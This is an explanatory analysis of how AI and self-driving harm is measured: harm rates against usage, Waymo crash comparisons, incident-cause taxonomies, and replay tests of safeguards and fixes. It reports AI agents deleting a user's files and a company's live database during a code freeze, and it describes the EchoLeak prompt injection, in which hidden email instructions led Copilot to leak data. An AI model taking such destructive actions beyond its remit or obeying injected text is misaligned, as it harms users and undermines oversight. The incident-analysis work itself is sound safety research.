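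The harm rate was 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60 in 2024 and 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 in 2025. Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so the rate fell to about 0.55 of its 2024 value. The paper inverts this division as 3/1.7, but its result of 0.55 is correct. The researchers classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence.

They also estimate how firmly the numbers support that label. They give each number an uncertainty factor, where a factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. They chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, by rough judgement. A program then draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as too small to classify. This gives weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

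With the published inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the second figure from the first, divides only the resulting 68% among the trajectories as a penalty for uncertainty about the direction, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that the rate fell. The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other, so an error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the rate.

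### Where the fall comes from

The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes entirely from OpenAI's test results. The 2024 rate is 0.60 because the researchers applied the 60% figure to every month of that year. The 2025 rate is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, with each month weighted by its number of users. The estimate shows what would have happened if real conversations on every chatbot had gone the way OpenAI's test conversations did, and it is not based on an observed drop in harmful conversations.

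The level is doubtful because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, and models probably do better on ordinary ones. The trend is also less certain than it looks. Mengesha and colleagues note that OpenAI published some results only as graphs or relative changes, that users can select older models, and that the models differ in how much they degrade over long conversations.

The conclusion depends much more on whether ChatGPT improved in real use as it did in the tests than on whether the results extend to other companies. Suppose ChatGPT had 60% of the relevant conversations from August 2025, and every other chatbot continued to give undesired responses 60% of the time. If the number of users grew steadily through the year, the overall rate for 2025 would still fall, to about 0.44, though this is a smaller fall than the published one. To check whether ChatGPT improved in real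 use, outsiders would need a random sample of real conversations.

An average over all users can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the high-profile suicides involved teenagers. The researchers point out that companion services such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what they say, and suggest analyzing these services separately. A developer could also use its own logs to track the rate of bad answers by age group and by month. Monthly figures would show when the rate changed. In the estimate, the rate doesn't improve until August 2025, so bad answers would have continued to rise with use for the first seven months of the year.

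### Crash reports and miles

Automated driving has better data because cars record their miles. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of impact (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects that might need a recall. No national rule requires companies to report miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

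The reports need cleaning before their counts are divided by use. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. Many of the duplicates arose because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported each Cruise crash. The researchers then cut the count to 736 by dropping incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car.

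A change in the reporting rules can look like a change in safety. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to the NHTSA reports, in which crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that miles rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Their method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. But on 16 June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold from almost any contact to something closer to what police would record.

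At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports, roughly 740 more than NHTSA recorded. If 60% of the miles came after the reporting threshold changed, the new threshold could explain the whole difference by removing about 70% of later reports. That is possible because Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the 736 earlier crashes serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a reasonable person to report to the police. The cars may well have become safer in 2025, but these two counts aren't enough to establish that.

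### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with these rates per million miles:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

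Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also correct for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. They count every crash that meets the definition, regardless of fault.

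Kusano and colleagues' 2025 study of 56.7 million Waymo miles divided crashes into eleven types. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, notes that the study's largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives that reduction as 96% and also reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The latest data cover nearly five times as many miles and again show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

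Minor crashes are the hardest to compare. Waymo has had to report scrapes that a human driver would not report. In 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and Waymo says nobody can reliably estimate how often humans have such crashes. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its public data site on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). This is defensible because these outcomes matter most and police miss fewer of them. The headline figures now leave out minor crashes, though Waymo still publishes those rates as downloads.

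The correction for unreported injury crashes increases Waymo's advantage, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Without it, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

Even seemingly objective measures, such as injuries and tow-aways, need care. Jang found 791 crashes in which tow trucks took only the automated vehicle, against 159 in which they took the other one. Damage can't explain the difference, because the automated vehicle is usually the one that was hit, often while standing still. Operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers, but none remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

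About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Among crashes above a severity threshold, Jang found injuries in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the 38-point gap. Empty cars reduce injuries because nobody is inside to be hurt, but an engineer should not credit the driving software for that reduction.

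### An independent check

The IIHS study avoids having to correct for unreported crashes. Three researchers used the company's description of each crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. The test is subjective, and two of the three had to agree on each case, but it accounts for both the reporting threshold and human under-reporting.

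IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, compared with about 222 billion miles by human drivers. Smart Cities Dive reports the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%. For injury crashes, the difference was 81%, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), which is close to Waymo's own figure.

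The results by city show how much the benchmark matters. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap must come from Waymo's figure counting only crashes with injuries, while the IIHS figure counts any crash worth reporting. The choice of area probably matters too, because IIHS used human crashes from the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars operate. If those districts are busier and more dangerous, the IIHS benchmark understates Waymo's advantage over human drivers.

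In Austin, IIHS found Waymo's rate 4% higher, but on only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, there would be two or three crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would change the result by far more than 4%.

Both studies leave out freeways. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) also caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The low rates are therefore good evidence about mapped city streets but weak evidence about anywhere else.

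*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally. Compared with drivers of newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study is useful support because insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

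*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who do much the same job. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' and Cruise's was significantly higher. Cruise had driven less than a million driverless miles, but the difference between the two companies is a good reason not to publish a single rate for "driverless cars".

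### A usage index for frontier AI

Nobody has an equivalent of miles for chatbots and agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate one for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents. They compared how fast incidents and usage had grown since 2023, but didn't attempt a true rate.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, such as banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material. The usage index averages active users of ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which has double weight. Each series starts at 1 in the base year. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage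 index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by just over 80%.

To test this, they recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out. It fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception was the version in which the incident index contained only the company disclosures, most of which have no data for 2023.

Leaving series out can show whether one of them is driving the result, but not whether most of them share a bias. Dividing a count by exposure gives the harm rate multiplied by the capture share, so a fivefold fall in the capture share would produce the same drop with no gain in safety. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database is growing as AI failures become less newsworthy.

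They admit other weaknesses. The incident index mixes actual harm, misuse that a company stopped, and claims not yet judged in court. A company that invests more in detection finds more violations, which can make its product look worse. The usage index mostly reflects consumers, although the report is about business agents. "Reasoning" models also inflate the amount of text processed. Three yearly data points are too few to establish a trend statistically.

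The improvement is much smaller for the most closely matched numerator and denominator. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. This pair has its own faults and covers only one year. The index is reasonable evidence against the claim that rising incident counts show AI becoming more dangerous per use, but it can't help an engineer choose a fix because neither the numerator nor the denominator isolates a particular failure mode.

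### Restricting use or repairing the system

Total harm is exposure multiplied by the harm rate, so a company can reduce harm by limiting use or by making each use safer. Mengesha and colleagues suggest controlling deployment or access where the harm comes mainly from exposure, and working on the harm mechanism where it comes mainly from the rate. This is a sensible starting point, but the better choice also depends on what people would do instead if use were limited and how quickly a repair could work.

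In the self-harm estimate, growing use drove the increase in harm, but fixing the chatbots' answers still looks much better than restricting access. At a bad-answer rate of 33%, chatbots would have had to turn away about 4.8 million of 2025's 12 million conversations to bring bad answers back down to 2.4 million, and most of the conversations turned away would have gone well. At the 8% rate assumed for late 2025, 12 million conversations would produce about 1 million bad answers, and use could grow to 30 million conversations before the total returned to 2.4 million. If the real rate is much higher than 8%, the case for restriction is stronger.

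The alternative to a self-driving car is usually a human driver. By Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same 271.3 million miles would have had 841 more injury crashes, so taking its cars off those streets would probably increase harm. Cruise's higher crash rate in San Francisco was instead a reason to limit its cars until engineers had found the problem. A single crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian eventually led to the programme's shutdown.

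Where repair is the better choice, separate rates for each type of failure show where harm remains. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is 48% lower than the human benchmark. These crashes still make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark, because its rates for other types are even further below the benchmark. A chart of shares alone would therefore make Waymo look bad at avoiding them. As the largest remaining group, they are the obvious place to look for the next improvement.

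Automated cars run into someone in only a minority of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% lower than human drivers', while its rate of being rear-ended was only 40% lower. Better detection of the car in front would therefore prevent few of the remaining crashes. Engineers would do better to examine what the car did just before someone hit it, including whether it braked harder than the driver behind expected.

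## Finding the causes behind the incidents

Waymo's largest remaining group of injury crashes is labeled "front-to-rear", which describes only the result. To prevent these crashes, engineers have to find out why they happen. A car might brake because it mistakes a plastic bag for a rock, or because it picks its lane too late. These faults need different repairs, probably by different teams.

A harm category is even less help in finding a repair. A manager at the company that makes the scribe can't assign "harm to reputation" to an engineer, because no part of the software produces it. She can assign a failure mode, such as "the language model adds drug use that isn't in the transcript", or a contributing cause, such as "doctors see the draft only after the patient has left". Someone can try to fix either one and test whether the fix worked.

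Sorting by harm also groups unlike failures together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) repeats an example of two accidents that involved the same autonomous vehicle and similar harm, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. They would look like the same problem in a database that records only the harm.

### Harm labels and cause labels

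A framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies AI incidents by harm. It separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they can't observe directly or which has no physical effect. The MIT AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy is also mainly about harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains.

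Other schemes classify incidents by cause. The MIT repository's causal taxonomy, described in *The AI risk repository* (2024), covers who or what caused a risk, whether they intended it, and when it arose. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a more technical taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), designed to record what a system was for, which technology it used and what probably went wrong inside it.

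An analyst might code Rebecca Green's case, in which an AI scribe put invented drug use into her medical record, like this:

| Scheme | Classifies by | Likely code |
|---|---|---|
| CSET framework | Harm | Intangible harm |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Harm | Misinformation, or AI system failures and limitations |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause | An AI system, unintentionally, after deployment |
| GMF | Cause | Goal: write clinical notes. Method: speech recognition and a language model. Potential causes: a misheard word or an invented claim |

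An engineer can't tell from the harm labels what to repair. MIT's causal code doesn't help her much either, because the same code would fit almost every error a scribe makes. It is more useful for separating accidents from deliberate attacks, which a company may assign to different teams. Only the GMF code points to parts of the software, and it leaves her with two possible causes.

GMF labels mark whether a cause is known or only potential. Pittaras and McGregor added a role for expert judgement because outsiders seldom know the exact cause. Even a plausible technical label can be too vague to act on. The AI Incident Database attributes the offensive remarks of Luda, a Korean chatbot, to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller records could show whether the instructions given to the people who rated a chatbot's answers had biased the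 chatbot. If they had, developers could rewrite those instructions, which is a more specific task than reducing "distributional bias".

Harm labels are still necessary for judging severity and deciding whom to warn. Sidhu and colleagues argue that a database can use several taxonomies at once because each helps answer a different question.

### Investigating one incident

A causal investigation starts with a timeline. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, and a scribe's error leads to another doctor prescribing it. The case and its numbers are invented:

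- 08:00: the vendor installs an update.
- 09:02: the patient mentions her allergy while a trolley rattles past. The transcript omits the sentence.
- 09:14: the language model writes "no known allergies" in the draft note.
- 09:15: the doctor signs the note after four seconds.
- Next day: a second doctor reads the note and prescribes penicillin. The patient has a reaction.

The engineers then ask of each item whether the event would have happened without it. If the doctor had read the draft, he would probably have corrected it, so the unread draft is a contributing cause. The engineers test the noise with repeated runs because the software may give different results on the same recording. They run the original audio 100 times, and the allergy goes missing in 60 runs. With the trolley noise filtered out, it goes missing in 3, so the noise contributed. The previous version of the software omits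 the allergy in 58 runs, so the update probably didn't contribute, although the timeline made it look suspicious.

The test can miss a real cause when another cause would have had the same effect. Suppose the clinic's template also prints "no known allergies" whenever that field is empty. Removing only the model's phrase or only the template's default would then change nothing, so the engineers have to remove both to see that they matter. The test also counts too many things as causes. For example, the reaction wouldn't have happened if the patient had stayed at home. Investigators usually keep only the factors that someone could reasonably change.

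Technical staff may also stop looking for causes once they find a technical fault. Ezell and colleagues cite as a model the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a checklist that aviation investigators use. It has four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the organisation. In the penicillin case, the unsafe act is signing an unread note. The doctor may have been running late, the clinic may never have checked whether doctors read their drafts, and its managers may have bought the scribe to fit in more appointments.

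A fault tree shows how the causes combine. It starts with the harmful event and works backwards:

- A doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who reported an allergy. This requires all three of the following:
  - The draft wrongly says "no known allergies". Either of these is enough:
    - The transcript misses the allergy, and the model fills the gap.
    - The transcript includes the allergy, and the model contradicts it.
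  - The first doctor signs the draft without correcting it.
  - A later doctor relies on the note.

With measured rates, the tree also shows how often the incident would occur. Suppose the transcript misses this allergy in 200 of 10,000 consultations in which a patient reports it. The model fills the gap with the false phrase in half of those, producing 100 wrong drafts, and contradicts a correct transcript in another 10. Doctors sign 40% of the 110 wrong drafts uncorrected, leaving 44 wrong notes. If a later doctor prescribes penicillin based on a quarter of those notes, 11 patients receive it.

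When alternatives can't happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. When several conditions must all hold, the probability is the product of their rates. As in the capture-share formula, each rate has to come from cases that met the earlier conditions. For example, doctors may correct 90% of all scribe errors and still miss most false allergy entries, because they expect to read "no known allergies".

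### Logs and context for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line, have more places where something can go wrong. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include training data, training methods, the standing instructions in the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
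- Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as a vague request, excessive permissions or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing information, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying it out. The label doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which comes last in the chain of causes. An investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood the request" has described the failure but hasn't yet found what to change.

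Claude's deletion of William Baude's lecture notes shows what evidence an investigation would need. These explanations are hypotheses, matched with the kinds of evidence that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping:

| Possible cause | Group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous | Contextual | The user's exact prompt |
| Claude could delete files that the task didn't involve | Contextual | The tool's permissions at the time |
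| Claude took the notes for spare copies | Cognitive | The model's written reasoning and its actions |
| The scaffolding failed to pass on a warning | System | Inputs and outputs of each component |
| An update changed how Claude handled files | System | The version number and change log |

The OECD's entry on the case lacks this evidence, as news reports usually do, so a reader cannot rule out any of the five explanations.

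The same problem arises with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of untrusted text might fix the first failure but probably not the second. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but outsiders would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the details of the patch to judge how much risk remains.

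Even complete logs may not show why an incident happened, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. Investigators may therefore need to rerun the incident on the same model version with the same settings. Developers may also have deleted the logs by the time investigators need them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. They recommend keeping logs longer where an agent handles money or other sensitive matters, which would help investigators but leave more private data in storage.

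Sometimes a developer can't identify a single cause even with all the records. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. Testing each change separately could have missed such an effect.

### Why studies disagree about the main cause

Several research teams have coded hundreds of incidents by cause, and their results seem to recommend opposite priorities.

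Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Each incident had to involve a person under 18 who plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. The researchers gave each incident one primary failure mode, the one they judged most directly involved in the harm:

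| Group of failure modes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse and abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour and technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms", meaning that a system didn't show the care or age-appropriateness expected in its setting. Malicious use accounted for 228 incidents, and breaches of rules or governance for 227. Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, accounted for only 47. The researchers conclude that testing models isn't enough to protect children. They recommend measures such as reliable age checks and restrictions on depicting real people without their consent.

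Two coders separately labeled 150 of the incidents. Their agreement was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On a similar scale, agreement was 0.58 for "worst-case flags", which mark incidents where the reports didn't confirm that harm had fully occurred. By the usual convention, a score above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore call every finding about failure modes provisional.

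The totals for the four groups are probably more reliable than 0.67 suggests. The coders had the most trouble separating contextual norm violations from governance failures, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within one group, so confusing the two wouldn't change the group totals.

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied publicly documented chatbot failures and reached a very different result. They attributed 76% of the failures to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws. A company that read only this study would put most of its effort into fixing the model.

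Much of the disagreement comes from which incidents each team included. Le Jeune and colleagues accepted only systems that take in and produce text, and only failures that could harm the company deploying them. Most of the conversation also had to be public, and conversations usually become public because the chatbot answered badly. These rules exclude a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used a "nudification" app to make fake nude images of classmates. The app did what its users wanted and hurt people who were neither its users nor its owners.

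A third study suggests how strongly such rules can affect the result. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Hallucination was common among systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure mode for images, video and audio. Failures in development caused most of the harm to people and organisations that used or supplied the system, but failures in use caused the vast majority of harm to everyone else. Restricting a sample to text would therefore raise the share of model flaws, as would restricting it to harm suffered by the deployer.

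The available labels also affect which cause gets recorded. My AI, a chatbot Snap put into an app popular with teenagers, discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues call this primarily a violation of contextual norms, not a model defect. RealHarm's causal labels have no category for deploying a chatbot in the wrong setting, so a coder using them would probably have to choose "model flaw". The work would then go to a different team than if the cause were recorded as a deployment problem.

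Li and colleagues list failure to comply with contextual norms as a development problem, although they define it more narrowly than Jiao and colleagues do and give gibberish as one example. Many of the 398 norm violations in Jiao and colleagues' data concern where people used a system, so not all of them should count as model failures. But counting them all would raise the model group from 196 to 594 incidents and make it the largest, at 45%. The finding that model defects are a small minority therefore depends heavily on how this one category is classified.

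Internal records give yet another picture. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined severe incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, in the study that also found people reporting 38.3% of incidents. They used engineers' notes and root-cause analyses, which outsiders never see:

| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
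| Infrastructure, such as faulty hardware or networks | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in the code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Errors by operators | 12.7% |

"Model flaw" isn't on the list, largely because most of these incidents were outages, slow responses or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output or faulty content filters, and even those weren't necessarily caused by the model. Chen and colleagues found that a worn-out graphics processor can make a service produce gibberish, which a journalist with only a screenshot would probably blame on the model.

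The two coders' agreement on root causes was 0.93, far higher than in the study of children. Engineers' notes probably make causes easier to identify, but the researchers also did several rounds of labeling and reported the best one, so the figure somewhat overstates the agreement.

The Microsoft records also show that you can't reliably infer an incident's cause from how it ended. Bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. Returning to an earlier version or improvising a workaround was often quicker, and about a fifth of incidents resolved themselves. A team that counted only its code fixes would therefore underestimate how many incidents were caused by bugs.

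None of these distributions is a general breakdown of why AI fails. The Microsoft figures are useful to someone running a cloud service. RealHarm is a reasonable place for a chatbot developer to look for examples, but Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating its 68 documented failures as a quantitative benchmark. A school choosing software would learn more from the study of children. To set its own priorities, each of these organizations would do better to classify a random sample of its own failures.

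### Grouping incidents by cause

Grouping incidents by cause can reveal a problem that is spread across several harm categories. Jiao and colleagues found 146 incidents in which the primary failure was a design that encouraged people to rely on a system too much or to treat it as human. Psychological harm was the main harm to an individual in only 49 of them. A team that looked only at psychological harm would miss the other 97, although changing the design might also help with many of those.

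This works only if the group is narrow enough for one repair. The 398 violations of contextual norms range over many products and settings, so no single change could fix them all. "The chatbot continues a romantic role-play after the user says she is 13" is narrow enough that the team can find the relevant code or training data and write a test.

Giving each incident a single cause hides the others. In Baltimore, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure. They note that nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response, but this contributing failure doesn't appear in their counts. They also attribute the severity of the harm to the escalation procedure. Engineers who rely on the label would work on the detector, even though the school's procedure may be easier to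 fix.

In another example, a chatbot generates made-up facts, and a lawyer includes them in a court filing without checking. Li and colleagues coded both hallucination and improper use as causes, because the harm required both. If coders could record only one cause, they would have to leave out either the chatbot's error or the lawyer's.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose a file holds 100 harmful scribe errors. The scribe wrote something false in all 100, and in 80 of them the doctor signed without reading. The totals depend on how the coder chooses:

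| Coding rule | Scribe error | Unread draft |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last failure before the harm | 20 | 80 |
| Only the first failure | 100 | 0 |
| Every contributing cause | 100 | 80 |

Under the first rule, the software seems to account for a fifth of the problem, although none of the 100 errors would have happened without it. The second rule doesn't count the unread drafts at all. Only the third rule shows both places where someone could have stopped the harm. Its percentages correctly add up to 180%, because an error can have more than one cause.

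Allowing several labels doesn't guarantee that coders will find several causes. Li and colleagues could record every failure mode that applied to an incident, and they sorted the failure modes by whether they arose in design, development, release or use. Their totals for the four stages add up to 540 across 499 incidents, so if every incident had at least one label, at most 41 had recorded causes in more than one stage. Some incidents may have had only one cause, but news reports often lack the detail to show a second.

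Engineers should mark each possible cause as present, absent or unknown. If a news story about a false clinical note doesn't mention whether the doctor read the draft, they should mark "unread draft" as unknown. Marking it as absent would make the software look like the only cause in the cases with the least evidence.

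## Estimating what a fix would have prevented

Knowing a contributing cause suggests a fix but doesn't show the fix's preventable share, the fraction of events of one kind that it would stop. If an AI scribe would make 1,000 harmful errors of one kind next year and a fix has a preventable share of 30%, the fix prevents 300 of them. Engineers can calculate the share from harm rates measured under the same conditions:

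preventable share = 1 − (harm rate with the fix ÷ harm rate without it)

Most fixes work in several steps, and each step misses some errors. Suppose engineers add a program that checks every sentence of a draft note against the transcript and flags those without support. In 100 hypothetical notes that falsely report drug use, the language model invented the claim in 60, and the speech recogniser misheard a word in the other 40. The program misses all 40 misheard cases because the transcript contains the same mistake. It flags 90% of the other 60, or 54, and doctors delete the flagged sentence in 80% of those. The fix therefore prevents about 43 of the 100 errors, even though the program flags 90% of the claims the model invented.

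The preventable share also depends on which events the engineers test. Suppose a fix stops 80% of glaring errors and 20% of subtle ones. If glaring errors make up 90% of the complaints file but only 30% of all errors, the fix would stop 74% of the errors in the file but 38% of all errors. Engineers who know the real mix from a random audit can estimate the preventable share for each type and weight the results by that mix.

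Estimates of what a fix would have prevented usually come from replaying recorded failures against a safeguard, asking experts to judge past cases, or running controlled tests of a changed system.

### Replaying recorded conversations

In 2025, Le Jeune and colleagues tested safeguards by replaying chatbot failures from RealHarm, a collection they had built. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, and kept the 68 conversations they could document. They attributed most of these failures to flaws in the model. For each conversation, they also made a corrected version by having GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies and then editing them by hand. In one original, Meta's BlenderBot calls a Dutch politician a terrorist, while in the corrected version it explains what the word means. A good safeguard should flag the original and pass the corrected version.

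They tested ten moderation systems, which screen messages for harmful content, and three general-purpose language models that they instructed to do the same job:

| System | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 76% | 51% |
| LangChain evaluator | 69% | 12% |
| Lakera | 56% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 50% | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 43% | 18% |
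| Mistral Moderation | 43% | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 35% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12% | 0% |
| Perspective | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75% | 3% |

Each false-alarm rate in the table is the number of corrected conversations flagged, divided by 68. The paper's own "false positive rate" is the same count divided by the number of alarms, which gives 40% for LLM Guard.

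Many of the failures were false statements, and a filter with no source of facts can't detect a false claim that a politician is a terrorist. Most of the systems also couldn't follow a conversation over several turns, and none had information about what a particular company's chatbot was allowed to promise.

The scoring probably overstates how well some of the filters work. For filters that read one message at a time, the researchers counted a failure as caught if any message set off the filter, including the user's. In the corrected conversations, they checked only the chatbot's messages. A filter that reacted to an offensive question would therefore be credited with catching the original failure and with no false alarm on the correction, even if it couldn't tell the bad reply from the good one. The three language models had a different advantage, because their instructions listed hazard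 categories that the researchers had drawn from the same review of incidents.

When failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the failures caught. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations go wrong. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about 7,300 others, while Azure's system would catch 49 and wrongly flag about 1,500. Ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer false alarms than corrected versions of notorious ones, but a company should measure this before blocking replies.

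These figures are for systems from early 2025, and all three general-purpose models have since had several successors. The figures are better evidence of which failures are hard to catch than of how well a company's current filter works.

### Rebuilding incidents for AI agents

A recorded conversation can't show what a newer agent would do in the same situation. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuilt the situations offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* and let current models act in them. In one case, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent had deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to the report, the cause was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. The researchers built a software project whose tests use the live database, and a matched control whose tests use a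 temporary one. Models asked to fix a bug wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

The effect of a cause is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm with the cause present) − P(harm with the cause removed)

The researchers built 108 such pairs from 96 incidents. Agents based on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present, and in at most 1% without it. Removing the cause therefore prevented at least 94% of the harm, but the experiment's design nearly guaranteed this because the researchers accepted a control only if an agent told to act recklessly did no harm in it. The result is good evidence that the causes named in the reports were real, though it doesn't show how completely a company could remove them from its own systems.

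Their tests of practical fixes are more useful for that. The five models caused no harm when a user had to confirm the action, or when software tracked where data came from and where it could go. Checks for particular text worked less well because rephrased attacks still got through. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for every model, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%.

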